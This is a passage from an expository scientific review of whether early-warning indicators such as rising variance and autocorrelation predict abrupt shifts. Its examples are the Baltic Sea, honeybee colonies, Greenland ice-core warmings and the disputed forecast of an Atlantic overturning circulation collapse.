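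The Baltic may not have crossed a bifurcation. Inflows of salty, oxygen-rich water from the North Sea had been lacking since the early 1980s, and temperature, salinity and other outside conditions reached extreme levels around the time of the shift. The abrupt change in the food web could have been a direct response to these extremes. *Pseudocalanus* lives in deep water between a layer with too little oxygen and one with too little salt, so measurements of oxygen and salinity would have shown its habitat shrinking.

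A method for finding breaks in a time series did better than the indicators of slowing down. It compares how well models with a break in different years fit the data. Lindegren and colleagues report that the fit began to improve two to four years before the shift. But a version that also estimates the chance of a false alarm gave no significant alert for *Acartia* until 1990. They studied only one sea and one shift, whose date they already knew, so they couldn't measure how often the method would give a false alarm elsewhere.

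### Ten beehives

Proverbio and colleagues used data from ten honeybee colonies kept in northern Italy in 2018. Beekeepers treated five colonies against *Varroa*, a parasitic mite, and left five others, 4 kilometres away, untreated and infested. Four of the infested colonies collapsed, and all the treated ones survived. From August to November, a sensor in each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes. Healthy bees keep the hive at about 35 °C in summer, so a falling or unsteady temperature might reveal a weakening colony.

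There is good theoretical reason to expect slowing down before a bee colony collapses. In all three colony models that Proverbio and colleagues examined, a rising death rate among foraging bees shrinks the colony to zero at a transcritical bifurcation. They then simulated the simplest model at ten fixed death rates and tested whether variance and autocorrelation rose from each rate to the next. With one year of data at each rate, they found no lasting significant trend, however frequent the measurements. They needed about 1,600 days of data at each rate to find significant trends. A real colony would provide far less data, because an infested colony can pass through the whole range of death rates and collapse within a year or two.

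In the real hives, variance and autocorrelation often rose, but they rose in surviving colonies too. The table gives each indicator's AUC for separating collapsing from surviving colonies.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Ten colonies are too few to rank these indicators. If each colony provided one score, an indicator unrelated to the outcome would give AUCs with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.19. All six values lie within 0.19 of 0.5. The data therefore don't show that mean temperature is better than variance, or that variance is worse than guessing.

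The individual alarms also did not separate infested hives from treated ones. Proverbio and colleagues used the best-performing threshold for falling mean temperature to look for alarms that lasted at least five days. With daily averages, the alarm went off in all five treated hives but only three of the five infested ones. With the 20-minute readings, it went off in all ten. Hives cool in autumn whether or not they are dying, and in several hives the temperature held steady while the number of bees fell.

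Mite treatment alone would have correctly predicted the outcome for nine of the ten colonies. The experiment was designed to compare treated and untreated colonies, so mites would predict outcomes less well in ordinary apiaries, but beekeepers can at least check for them directly.

### Weak indicators or few bifurcations

Most of the shifts in these records may not have been bifurcations, in which case theory gave little reason to expect a warning. O'Brien and colleagues favour this explanation and recommend that ecologists move away from the concept of critical transitions. They cite their own four cases out of 18, the Danish and American lakes in which chlorophyll showed no sign of two states, and a global meta-analysis of how ecosystems respond to stress, which found no consistent evidence of tipping points.

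Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, by contrast, call shallow lakes the standard example of bifurcation-induced tipping and expect slowing down there more than in any other ecosystem they review. The two positions are partly compatible, because several of the nine lakes are deep, and the feedback between plants and murky water that makes a fold plausible occurs in shallow lakes. A fold in the plants also might not show up in plankton counts, just as it did not show up in chlorophyll in Lake Veluwe.

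Many shifts may have come without a warning because few of them involved bifurcations, but that can't explain the false alarms in systems that did not shift, or the poor results where a bifurcation was most plausible. Among the series that O'Brien and colleagues classed as critical transitions, the best type of window detected only 53% to 54% of them on average across indicators. The indicators also did no better than chance for beehives, although the beehive models all have a bifurcation. These failures suggest that the records were too short, too noisy or of the wrong variable.

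Some systems may also have a fold but leave their old state before reaching it. Gsell and colleagues found autocorrelations far below 1 just before several shifts. They think outside disturbances probably triggered real transitions well before the tipping point, but they also suspect that infrequent sampling lowered the autocorrelations.

Scheffer responded to Gsell's results in Resource (2017), Wageningen University's magazine. He said that chance affects every shift, so nobody can predict one, and that his group now speaks of "indicators of resilience" instead of early-warning signals. Claiming to indicate resilience is more modest than claiming to warn of a shift, but it still needs testing. In the yeast experiments, a population could lose much of its resilience while its recovery rate stayed high. Few managers have an independent measure of resilience to check an indicator against.

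It matters little to a manager which explanation is right, because nobody can tell beforehand whether a shift will be a critical transition. O'Brien and colleagues needed data from after the break to find two states, and they needed conditions to have partly reversed to find hysteresis. Even if the indicators worked well on critical transitions, a manager would have to use them without knowing whether one was coming or some other kind of shift.

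Suppose an indicator gives an alarm before 80% of critical transitions and in 20% of other cases, including before other kinds of abrupt shift. If a quarter of abrupt shifts are critical transitions, an alarm precedes 35% of abrupt shifts. For a lake with a 5% chance of an abrupt shift in the next ten years, an alarm then raises that chance to about 8%. An alarm would raise it to 17% if every abrupt shift were a critical transition.

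## Abrupt climate changes of the past

Modern instruments have never recorded a large part of the climate system tipping, so climate scientists test early-warning signals on past abrupt changes preserved in ice and sediment. Hummel, Boers and Rypdal (2025) write in *Inconclusive early warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events across Greenland ice cores* that signals before such changes are the only empirical evidence that similar signals might appear before future tipping.

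### From a core to a time series

Snow that falls on Greenland in colder conditions contains less oxygen-18, a heavy isotope. Researchers measure the isotope ratio at regular depths along an ice core and date each depth, where possible by counting annual layers. The NGRIP core from northern Greenland has a measurement every 5 centimetres, or every 2.4 years on average over the past 60,000 years. Sediment cores provide similar records of dust or carbonate.

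The isotope ratio measures temperature only indirectly, because it also depends on where the moisture evaporated and in which season the snow fell. Hummel and colleagues cite a climate model in which winter sea ice in the North Atlantic affected the ratio more than temperature at the drilling site did.

Measurements taken at equal depth intervals in an ice core are unevenly spaced in time, because older layers are thinner and each sample covers more years. Most indicators need even time steps, so researchers interpolate. Interpolation, like filling gaps in a record, raises φ most where measurements are sparsest. For independent values four time steps apart, joining the measurements with straight lines gives a φ of about 0.91. Measurements in an ice core are sparsest in the oldest part, so interpolation makes φ fall towards the present and can hide real slowing. In a sediment core where mud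 built up increasingly slowly, interpolation would make φ rise.

Thinning also affects variance. If yearly values are independent with a variance of 1, a sample covering four years has a variance of 0.25, and one covering two years has a variance of 0.5. Variance could therefore double towards the present even in a stable climate. This effect should be small over a single cold period of about a thousand years.

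Diffusion of water molecules through the snow and ice smooths the record further and raises φ. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, argue that this smoothing is unrelated to the timing of climate shifts, so it should not raise φ specifically before transitions. This argument is more reassuring for a study of many transitions than for one that relies on a single record.

### Eight abrupt shifts

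*Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008) looked for rising autocorrelation before eight shifts. These were the end of the largely ice-free "greenhouse" world about 34 million years ago, the ends of the last four glaciations, two abrupt warmings as the last ice age ended (the Bølling-Allerød transition and the end of the Younger Dryas cold period), and the drying of North Africa about 5,000 years ago.

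Dakos et al. (2008) interpolated each record, subtracted a smooth curve and computed the lag-1 autocorrelation, φ, in a sliding window half as long as the record, using only data from before the shift. φ rose in all eight cases, with a Kendall's τ, which measures the consistency of the trend, between 0.17 and 0.83. They then compared each τ with those from 1,000 surrogate series made by each of three methods: shuffling, phase randomisation and a fitted AR(1) model.

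Three of the rises, those before the end of the greenhouse world, the last glaciation and the Younger Dryas, were unlikely to have arisen by chance. These records each had more than 450 data points. Dakos and colleagues accept that four of the other trends may well have arisen by chance. The North African record, for example, had only about 30 points before the shift, spaced almost a century apart, and gave some negative values of φ. A system that simply returns to a stable state cannot produce negative values, because exp(−αΔt) is always positive.

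Fisher's method, which combines the p-values from separate tests, gave a probability of around 0.003 for the whole set of results arising by chance. But a few strong results can produce a low combined value. For example, three records with p-values of 0.01 and five with p-values of 0.4 would give about 0.002. The combined result is therefore good evidence that φ rose in some of the records, but not that slowing preceded all eight shifts.

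Ditlevsen and Johnsen object that Dakos and colleagues relied on autocorrelation alone. Variance divided by the recovery time is σ²/2, where σ is the noise amplitude, so if the noise is constant, slower recovery should raise both variance and autocorrelation. Autocorrelation could rise while variance stayed flat only if the noise weakened just enough to offset the slower recovery, which they consider implausible. Requiring both signals protects against some false alarms, but weakening noise could then hide a real loss of stability.

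Dakos and colleagues chose well-known shifts for which other researchers had proposed a positive feedback. They chose them before seeing their own results, which avoided selecting records for their trends. But they examined no comparable periods without a shift, so we cannot estimate a false-alarm rate from their results.

### Seventeen warmings in Greenland

Dansgaard-Oeschger events are abrupt warmings that occurred repeatedly during the last ice age. Greenland warmed by 5 to 16.5 °C within a few decades, then cooled more gradually over centuries or millennia. Researchers call the cold periods stadials and the milder ones interstadials. Most studies of warning signals use 17 warmings from the past 60,000 years, including the Bølling-Allerød transition (DO-1) and the end of the Younger Dryas.

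With 17 events, researchers can compare the number of signals with the number expected by chance. If each event has a 5% chance of a false signal, there should be 0.85 false signals on average. Three or more would occur about 5% of the time, and four or more less than 1% of the time.

Researchers still dispute what caused the warmings. Proposed explanations include meltwater from ice sheets, volcanic cooling, changes in sea ice and an ocean circulation that oscillates on its own. The waiting times between warmings fit a random process without memory, which suggests that chance disturbances may have triggered the events. If so, the indicators had no approaching bifurcation to detect.

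Ditlevsen and Johnsen tested for early-warning signals in the NGRIP record and found no significant rise in variance and autocorrelation before any event. (Their text gives 17 events, though a figure caption gives 25.) They concluded that noise had caused the jumps and that early detection of such events "might be wishful thinking". The absence of signals does not justify so strong a conclusion. In their own simulated approach to a fold, autocorrelation was much more uncertain than variance, so a test that requires both to rise can easily miss real slowing.

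In *Early-Warning Signals for the Onsets of Greenland Interstadials*, Rypdal (2016) proposed that earlier studies had missed the signal by looking at all time scales at once. Slower fluctuations could mask a loss of stability in a fast part of the climate, with a response time of decades. Rypdal therefore used wavelets, which measure the strength of fluctuations of a given period at each point in a record, to examine periods of 40 to 60 years. He also used a related statistic, the local Hurst exponent, to estimate how long correlations lasted.

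Fluctuations strengthened significantly before two of the 17 Dansgaard-Oeschger events, and correlations also lengthened before one of those two. Boers (2018) notes in *Early-warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events in a high-resolution ice core record* that so few signals could be due to chance. At a 5% false-positive rate, two or more of the 17 events would show a false signal about 21% of the time.

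Boers tested the same idea on a version of the NGRIP record interpolated to 5-year steps instead of 20-year ones. He filtered out fluctuations with periods longer than 100 years and computed variance and φ in 200-year windows. Variance rose significantly before 12 events, φ before seven, and both before six.

To find out how many signals would arise by chance, Boers counted the signals before 17 random points in the record and repeated this 10,000 times. By this test, a result was significant with nine signals in variance, seven in φ, or five in both together. These thresholds are high, since four would have been enough if the test for each event had a true false-positive rate of 5%. A threshold of nine suggests that roughly 30% of random stretches produced a signal, although some of them may have contained real shifts between warm and cold conditions.

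### Changing the surrogates

Hummel and colleagues, including Boers, repeated the analysis. They reproduced his counts except for one event, where the original calculation had used the wrong indicator. To make his surrogates, Boers had removed any trend from each indicator curve and randomised the curve. Hummel and colleagues then randomised the isotope record instead and computed the indicators from each surrogate, which accounts for the overlap between windows.

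This change alone reduced the number of events with rising variance from 11 to 4, and the number with rising φ from 7 to 2. Later changes to the indicators and data preparation had little effect. The table gives the number of events with a significant signal in each study. For Rypdal, the columns refer to the corresponding wavelet statistics.

| Study | Variance | Autocorrelation | Both | Signals needed to beat chance |
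|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Johnsen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4, 4 and 1 |
| Rypdal | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4, 4 and 1 |
| Boers | 12 | 7 | 6 | 9, 7 and 5 |
| Hummel and colleagues | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4, 4 and 1 |

The last column gives the thresholds for variance, autocorrelation and both together. Boers's thresholds come from his random points, and the others come from the 5% false-positive rate. One joint signal is significant only if the two indicators vary independently in a stable climate. But a slow excursion can raise both by chance, so a single joint signal is weak evidence.

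Boers, and later Hummel and colleagues, found more rises in variance than expected by chance. Their results differ mainly on autocorrelation, which only just reached the threshold in Boers's test and fell short in Hummel and colleagues' test. Rising variance without rising autocorrelation could simply mean that the disturbances grew stronger. Hummel and colleagues also estimated the recovery rate with a method less sensitive to changes in the noise, and found significant slowing before only one event, DO-12.

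Other cores contain the same warmings and provide a partial check. No event had a significant rise in the same indicator in all six versions of the isotope record, which came from four cores. The number of events with rising variance ranged from zero in the GRIP core to five in the 5-year NGRIP record. Three events, DO-1, DO-6 and DO-12, had more consistent signals in the detailed records from NGRIP and another core, NEEM. Coarser sampling, or differences in local snowfall and laboratory processing, could hide a real signal in some cores. Hummel and colleagues therefore conclude that their results neither support nor rule out a bifurcation.

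### Choosing the frequency band

Rypdal had a physical reason to look at fast fluctuations, since the warmings took only decades. But he proposed looking at them after Ditlevsen and Johnsen had found no early-warning signals in the full range of frequencies, and he tested the idea on the same events in the same core. Boers then counted signals in 55 overlapping bands, with lower limits from 10 to 100 years and upper limits from 20 to 110. The band he emphasised, 10 to 50 years, had seven joint signals, which tied for the most of any band.

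The chance threshold of four for that band applies only if the band was chosen in advance. Searching many bands makes a false positive more likely, but these 55 overlap heavily, so the correction needed is smaller than their number suggests. Boers could have estimated the correction by repeating the search on each set of artificial data.

The choice of band weakens the claim that stability was lost specifically at periods of 10 to 50 years. It weakens the broader claim about fast fluctuations less, because Boers also found signals with the 100-year filter, which did not depend on the search. His result is not independent confirmation of Rypdal's, because both used NGRIP and their bands overlap only between 40 and 50 years. In another test, variance in the same core's dust record rose significantly before only two events, although dust and isotope levels are strongly correlated. Boers took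 this as a sign that the atmosphere had not triggered the warmings, but it could also mean that the early-warning signals were specific to the isotope record.

Fluctuations at still shorter periods may change in the opposite direction. In the EGRIP core, those with periods of 7 to 15 years often weakened hundreds of years before a warming. A convincing test would fix the band and the direction of change beforehand, then apply them to events that were not used to choose them.

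Boers wrote that the signals have "little predictive power" because they would produce many false alarms and give no lead time.

*Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events* (2025) avoids much of the dispute over bands by using the climate's response to volcanic eruptions. Eruptions, like deliberate disturbances in laboratory experiments, allow a direct search for slow recovery, provided their timing doesn't depend on the state of the climate.

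### The return to cold conditions

In *Statistical precursor signals for Dansgaard–Oeschger cooling transitions*, Mitsui and Boers (2024) examined the abrupt coolings that ended interstadials and found significant precursor signals in most interstadials longer than about 1,500 years but not in shorter ones. Hummel and colleagues describe these signals as robust across isotope and dust records from three cores, which is better agreement than anyone has found for the warmings.

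However, the signals come mainly from "rebound events", temporary rises in temperature that occurred decades to centuries before the final cooling. Such a rise near the end of a record can increase variance and autocorrelation without a steady loss of stability beforehand. The rebound might itself be a useful warning of these transitions, but other systems may not share it. Short interstadials may lack signals because they ended differently, or because they provide too few data to show a trend.

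### Slow forcing then, fast forcing now

Many of these past changes followed long periods of slowly changing conditions. The stadials that Hummel and colleagues analysed lasted about 1,600 years on average. Today's greenhouse forcing changes substantially within decades, which is too fast for some parts of the climate to follow. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, note that the usual indicators are not valid for a system that lags far behind its stable state.

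Suppose part of the climate takes 100 years to respond. If conditions change over 5,000 years, the response time is 2% of the forcing time, but if they change over 50 years, it is 200%. In the simulations by Clarke and colleagues, indicators computed over time had skill only when the response time was below about 10% of the forcing time.

Fast forcing also leaves too little time to collect data. One of Boers's windows spans 200 years, longer than most instrumental records, and a trend requires several windows. When the 2008 study appeared, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (2008) acknowledged that human influence was acting too fast for records to grow long enough to judge the climate as a whole. Dakos and colleagues were more hopeful about faster parts of the climate, such as regional atmospheric circulation, which might keep up with the forcing.

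Even a clear signal before an ancient transition would not show that the same method works on a slow system today. A missing signal is also limited evidence, because if noise caused the Greenland warmings, the absence of critical slowing down before them reveals little about a system that rising greenhouse gases are pushing towards a fold bifurcation.

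## The Atlantic overturning circulation, a warning without an outcome

In the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), warm water flows north near the surface, cools and sinks, and then flows back south at depth. Its collapse would cool the North Atlantic region and shift rainfall around the world. Instruments have never recorded a collapse, but in 2023 two researchers in Copenhagen used early-warning signals to estimate that one would occur around the middle of this century. Other climate scientists have since criticized each step of that estimate.

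### Why the circulation might tip

Surface water sinks in the far North Atlantic because it is cold and salty, and therefore dense. The circulation brings much of the salt. If it weakens, less salt arrives, the surface water becomes lighter and sinks less readily, and the circulation weakens further. Fresh water from rain, rivers and melting ice also makes the surface water lighter, which weakens the circulation.

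A model that goes back to the oceanographer Henry Stommel reduces this feedback to one equation. Let q be the strength of the flow, scaled so that it equals 1 when no fresh water is added. Let S be the amount by which fresh water has weakened it, so q = 1 − S, and let F be the supply of fresh water. As long as the flow runs north, it carries the fresh water away at a rate qS:

dS/dt = F − qS

In a steady state, F = q(1 − q). The right-hand side peaks at 0.25, when q = 0.5. As F slowly rises to 0.25, the flow weakens smoothly from 1 to 0.5. Above 0.25, the northward flow has no steady state, and the model moves to a weak, reversed flow. This threshold is a fold, and the recovery rate as F approaches it is √(1 − 4F). Halfway to the threshold, the flow has weakened by 15% and the recovery rate has fallen by 29%.

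It is less certain whether the real ocean has such a fold. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, made the circulation collapse in a complex climate model by adding fresh water. But *Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions whether such simulated collapses are transitions between two stable states or only temporary responses. Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, applied extreme forcing to 34 climate models. In all of them, winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface, which sustained a weakened circulation.

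### A temperature record in place of a current meter

Oceanographers have monitored the circulation continuously only since 2004, using moored instruments, submarine cables and satellites. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reports that the indicators gave up to 250 years' warning in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

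Researchers therefore use a fingerprint, a quantity with a longer record that should follow the circulation. The usual one is the sea-surface temperature of the subpolar gyre, a system of rotating currents in the northern North Atlantic. A weaker circulation brings less heat there, so the gyre should cool, or warm less than it otherwise would. To remove global warming, researchers subtract the global mean sea-surface temperature, multiplied by a factor β:

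fingerprint = gyre temperature − β × global mean

The choice of β strongly affects the fingerprint. If the oceans warm by 1 °C on average and the gyre by 0.5 °C, the fingerprint falls by 0.5 °C when β is 1 and by 1.5 °C when β is 2.

### From a warning to a date

In 2021, Boers reported early-warning signals in eight proxies for the circulation. As Chen and Tung describe it in *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023), he estimated the restoring rate (the negative of the recovery rate) in successive 70-year windows and found it approaching zero. They object that the method needs more than 120 years of data, while observations before the 1950s were very sparse. They also argue that two of the proxies had the wrong sign, and that the apparent decline disappears once the sign is corrected. On their reading, Boers's trend reached zero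 by 2020, but the circulation did not collapse.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, went further and estimated the date. They used monthly gyre temperatures from 1870 to 2020, with β set to 2, and fitted a noisy fold:

dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ) dt + σ dB

X is the fingerprint, σ dB is white noise, and m is the value of X at the fold. The constant A sets how strongly the system responds. The control parameter λ starts negative, and the stable state vanishes when λ reaches zero. Until then, the recovery rate is 2√(A|λ|).

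Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen did not say what λ represents physically. They assumed that the circulation was in equilibrium, with λ constant, until some starting year, and that λ then moved towards zero at a constant rate. They tried starting years from 1910 to 1950, and 1924 fitted best. Variance and autocorrelation, calculated in 50-year windows dated by their midpoints, rose above their baseline range around 1970.

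They then used two methods to estimate when the threshold would be reached. Extending the trend in λ from the windows gave 2057. Fitting the whole model by maximum likelihood gave 2065, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109. The second estimate was originally 2057, with an interval of 2025 to 2095, but Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2025) corrected it in *Author Correction* after Anders Gantzhorn Kristensen found an error in the code.

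The baseline is 54 years from the part of the record with the fewest measurements. If the circulation was not in equilibrium then, the baseline is not a valid reference for later changes. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic*, which uses bivalve shells as an archive, gives some reason for concern because the earlier of its two episodes of destabilization may overlap the baseline period.

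The fitted recovery times are also surprisingly short. Before 1924, the model's recovery rate is about 3.1 per year, so a disturbance falls to 37% of its size in about four months. By 2020 this takes about seven months. Yet the estimates by Clarke and colleagues imply that the overturning circulation takes between 15 and 300 years to respond. The fluctuations in the fingerprint may therefore depend mostly on how fast the sea surface gains and loses heat. A change in the depth of the well-mixed surface layer could slow the recovery, much as open water did in the sea-ice model, even if the overturning lost no stability.

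Even if the model is right, the time available for a warning is limited. With 50-year windows and the fitted values, a rise in variance becomes reliably detectable about 59 years before the threshold. By about 20 years before the threshold, the expected wait for a random shock to tip the system is shorter than the 50-year window.

### How far the date moves

In *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints* (2023), Ben-Yami, Skiba and colleagues showed that gaps and biases in the data, and the processing used to handle them, can distort the indicators. They also developed a method for carrying each dataset's published uncertainties through to variance and autocorrelation, and a conservative significance test that uses surrogate data.

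Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, argued that nobody can extrapolate a useful tipping date from historical data, even if the circulation has a tipping point and is approaching it. According to the news site TerraDaily, different fingerprints and datasets gave dates from 2050 to 8065. The method also produced a date for a linear system, which has no tipping point, when the forcing was nonlinear and the persistence of the noise changed.

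The most detailed reply is *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time* (Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues, 2026). Boers, who reported the signals in 2021, is a co-author.

Morr and colleagues first object that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's model has to tip. Every version of the model has a fold, and λ moves steadily towards it, so only the timing is left open. Morr and colleagues replaced the squared term with a cubic one, which can represent either a fold or a smooth, reversible decline. The cubic model fitted the record at least as well and scored better on two standard criteria for comparing models. Its best fit was a smooth decline without tipping.

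Morr and colleagues then generated 1,000 artificial records from that smooth model. About 75% passed Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's test for rising variance and autocorrelation. When Morr and colleagues applied the original dating method to the records, the dates clustered around the middle of this century, although none of the simulated systems was going to tip. This is probably the most damaging result, because it means the method would produce a date near 2065 whether or not the system was going to tip.

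The confidence interval is also too narrow, even if the fold model is correct, and much of the problem comes from A. The fingerprint must fall by α/(2A) from its baseline before the stable state disappears, where α is the initial recovery rate. That is about 1.8 °C with the published A of 0.86, but 3.8 °C with an A of 0.4 and the same recovery rate, in which case the decline seen so far would be a much smaller share of the total needed. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's method includes a penalty that makes the fit less likely to choose small values of A, and therefore late dates.

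To check the intervals, Morr and colleagues simulated systems with known tipping dates. When A was 0.05 and the true date was 3924, almost none of the 95% intervals contained the true date. With revised code, 45% did. When A was 0.4 and the true date was 2174, about 15% of the intervals were at least as early as the published one. The bias seemed to diminish for systems that matched the published estimates.

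| Analysis of the gyre fingerprint | Best estimate | 95% range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 2057 | 2025–2095 | Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen |
| Code corrected | 2065 | 2037–2109 | Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen |
| Code corrected, β = 1 | 2123 | 2075–2288 | Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen |
| Weaker Bayesian prior on A | 2122 | 2055–2512 | Morr and colleagues |
| No penalty on A | – | 2042–2834 | Morr and colleagues |
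| No penalty on A, revised code | – | 2042–5108 | Morr and colleagues |
| Cubic model | No tipping | – | Morr and colleagues |

The third objection concerns the fingerprint. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen justified a β of 2 on the grounds that high latitudes warm faster and that 1.95 best matched estimates of the circulation from ship surveys. Morr and colleagues found that the Pacific at similar latitudes had warmed only 1.02 times as fast as the global ocean. Their own fits to the only five survey values gave a β of 0.29 or 0.92, depending on how they aligned the two records. They also found that the original calculation had left out a step in weighting the grid cells by area and had included cells covered by sea ice. With both problems fixed, the fingerprint no longer passed the initial test for raised variance and autocorrelation.

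The rise in variance is partly an artefact of the dataset. Where early measurements are scarce, gap-filling pulls temperatures towards the average and lowers the variance, so the variance grew as more ships took measurements. Two other temperature datasets, which fill gaps differently, gave tipping dates spread over thousands of years.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen anticipated some of this. They state that their result depends on the model being approximately correct, and that the uncertainty is larger if other mechanisms are at work. They also reported the later date for a β of 1 and held that it did not change the overall conclusion. As evidence for a fold, they pointed out that its square-root curve closely matches simulated collapses in a range of climate models. But researchers caused those collapses by slowly adding fresh water, so the match is better evidence for the shape of the curve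 than for the claim that today's ocean is following it.

### Weaker, less stable, or due to collapse

The dispute over when the Atlantic overturning circulation might tip is separate from the question of whether it is changing. The circulation can weaken without losing stability, and even if it is losing stability, researchers may be unable to predict when it will tip.

The evidence for weakening is fairly substantial but contested. *The balance of evidence indicates a slowing AMOC* (2026) draws on temperature fingerprints and on work by Li and Liu, who found that only models with a weakening circulation could broadly reproduce the observed cooling and freshening of the gyre. They estimated that the circulation slowed by 0.1 to 0.3 sverdrups (million cubic metres of water per second) per decade from 1900 to 2005, or about 1 to 3 sverdrups in total. Some climate scientists attribute the cooling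 to the atmosphere. The 2026 paper argues that heat exchange with the air can't have caused the long-term swings in ocean heat because it has dampened them.

The Gulf Stream's path provides indirect evidence that the overturning has weakened. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, found that satellite data since 1993 and subsurface temperatures since 1965 show the current moving north near Cape Hatteras, as it does in their simulation when the overturning weakens. However, *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) suggests that neither system has weakened. *A Regime Shift in Atlantic Surface Currents Reveals a Step-like Decline* (2026) notes that the traditional proxies for the overturning don't match direct measurements from year to year.

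Future weakening is less disputed than past weakening. A study summarised in ICCI's *AMOC May Weaken by Around 50% This Century with Even “Moderate” Emissions* (2026) projects a decline of 42% to 58% by 2100. In Stommel's model, the fold occurs when the flow has halved, but in the models of Baker and colleagues the circulation persists in a weakened state. Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, consider a collapse unlikely this century, defining collapse as a flow below 6 sverdrups.

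The evidence on stability is weaker and mixed. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) and *A new indicator for the AMOC strength still gives no indication* (2024) have conflicting titles. The statistical case relies heavily on temperature records whose variance would have risen anyway as coverage improved. Morr and colleagues do not dispute that stability may already have declined.

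Van Westen and colleagues propose a signal based on the salt feedback instead of on fluctuations. If the circulation carries fresh water out of the Atlantic at its southern boundary, a weaker flow leaves more fresh water behind, which weakens it further. In their simulation, this freshwater transport reached a minimum before the circulation collapsed. Based on reanalyses, which combine observations with a model, they suggest that the present circulation is on the way to tipping. This seems a better kind of evidence than a trend in variance because it tests for the feedback directly, but the interpretation of the minimum still depends on a single simulated collapse.

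The evidence for any particular date is very weak. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) used salinity near the southern boundary instead of gyre temperature and estimated a mean collapse date of 2050, with an 80% interval of 2037 to 2064. This agrees with the mid-century estimate, but the study chose its observation sites where one simulated collapse was easiest to predict, and the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the real ocean differs from that model.

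### Testing warnings on simulated oceans

No collapse of the circulation has been observed, so *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions* (2026) says that these methods can be tested only in simulations with known outcomes. So far the results give little support to the gyre fingerprint. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* reports that the usual indicators, applied to gyre temperatures, gave no warning before the collapse that van Westen and colleagues simulated. Van Westen and colleagues found that the classical signals depended on which interval before the collapse they analysed.

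Measuring an indicator's false-alarm rate requires simulations in which the circulation doesn't collapse. Nathaniel and colleagues used ten runs of a NASA climate model under the same moderate emissions. The circulation shifted to a much weaker state in two runs but not in the other eight, and their prediction-error indicator distinguished the two groups. This is a fairer test than most because all ten runs had the same forcing. However, with only two tipping runs, an indicator that ranked the runs at random would have a 1 in 45 chance of putting both at the top.

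A simulated ocean is also far better observed than the real one. To make the test realistic, researchers can sample the model only where and when instruments would, add measurement errors, and apply the warning method to the resulting data. *Predictability of climate tipping focusing on the internal variability* (2024) uses a version of this approach with tipping and non-tipping scenarios. It varies the error in the measured circulation from 0.1 to 2 sverdrups and the interval between measurements from one year to twenty. Such an experiment can show, before any money is spent, whether a longer record, a better instrument or a different site would improve a warning.

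Two larger projects could extend these tests. The Tipping Points Modelling Intercomparison Project (TipMIP) runs the same experiments on different climate models, so researchers can develop a warning method on one model and test it on another. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which helped to fund the critique by Morr and colleagues, runs a programme called Forecasting Tipping Points that combines models with new observations and includes the subpolar gyre among its targets. A method that failed across many simulated oceans would be hard to trust in the real one. Success would be less conclusive, because the models may share errors and, if Baker and colleagues are right about the Southern Ocean winds, many of them will contain no full collapse to predict.

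## Human societies, markets and epidemics

Stock markets crash and epidemics return often enough for researchers to count correct and false alarms, which they cannot do for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation because nobody has observed one. These systems are difficult because people anticipate events, copy one another and react to warnings. An indicator may rise because people's expectations have changed, even if the system's stability has not, and publishing the indicator may change what happens next.

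### Known and assumed thresholds

People call many abrupt social changes tipping points without identifying a threshold. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for changes with three properties: a self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold where a small change in conditions has a large effect, and persistence, which makes the change hard to reverse. It describes the feedback by its loop gain g, the further change that one unit of change causes. If g is 0.8, a change of 1 causes another 0.8, then 0.64 and so on, for a total of 5. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the change keeps itself going.

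For an epidemic, the loop gain is the reproduction number R, the average number of people each case infects, which epidemiologists can estimate. The threshold at R = 1 is a transcritical bifurcation, so theory predicts slowing down before it. Researchers can describe feedbacks such as panic selling in a stock market or conformity in an ancient village, but they don't know the gain or where the threshold lies. An outbreak may not persist, so it need not be a tipping point in the strict sense used by Abrams and colleagues, but it is still the fairest test of slowing down in a human system.

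### Second waves of COVID-19

If infected people recover at a rate γ, an excess of cases fades at the rate

α = γ(1 − R)

With an infectious period of five days, γ is 0.2 per day. As R rises from 0.5 to 0.9, α falls from 0.10 to 0.02 per day, so the excess takes 50 days instead of 10 to shrink to 37% of its initial size. The lag-1 autocorrelation of daily counts, φ, rises only from 0.90 to 0.98.

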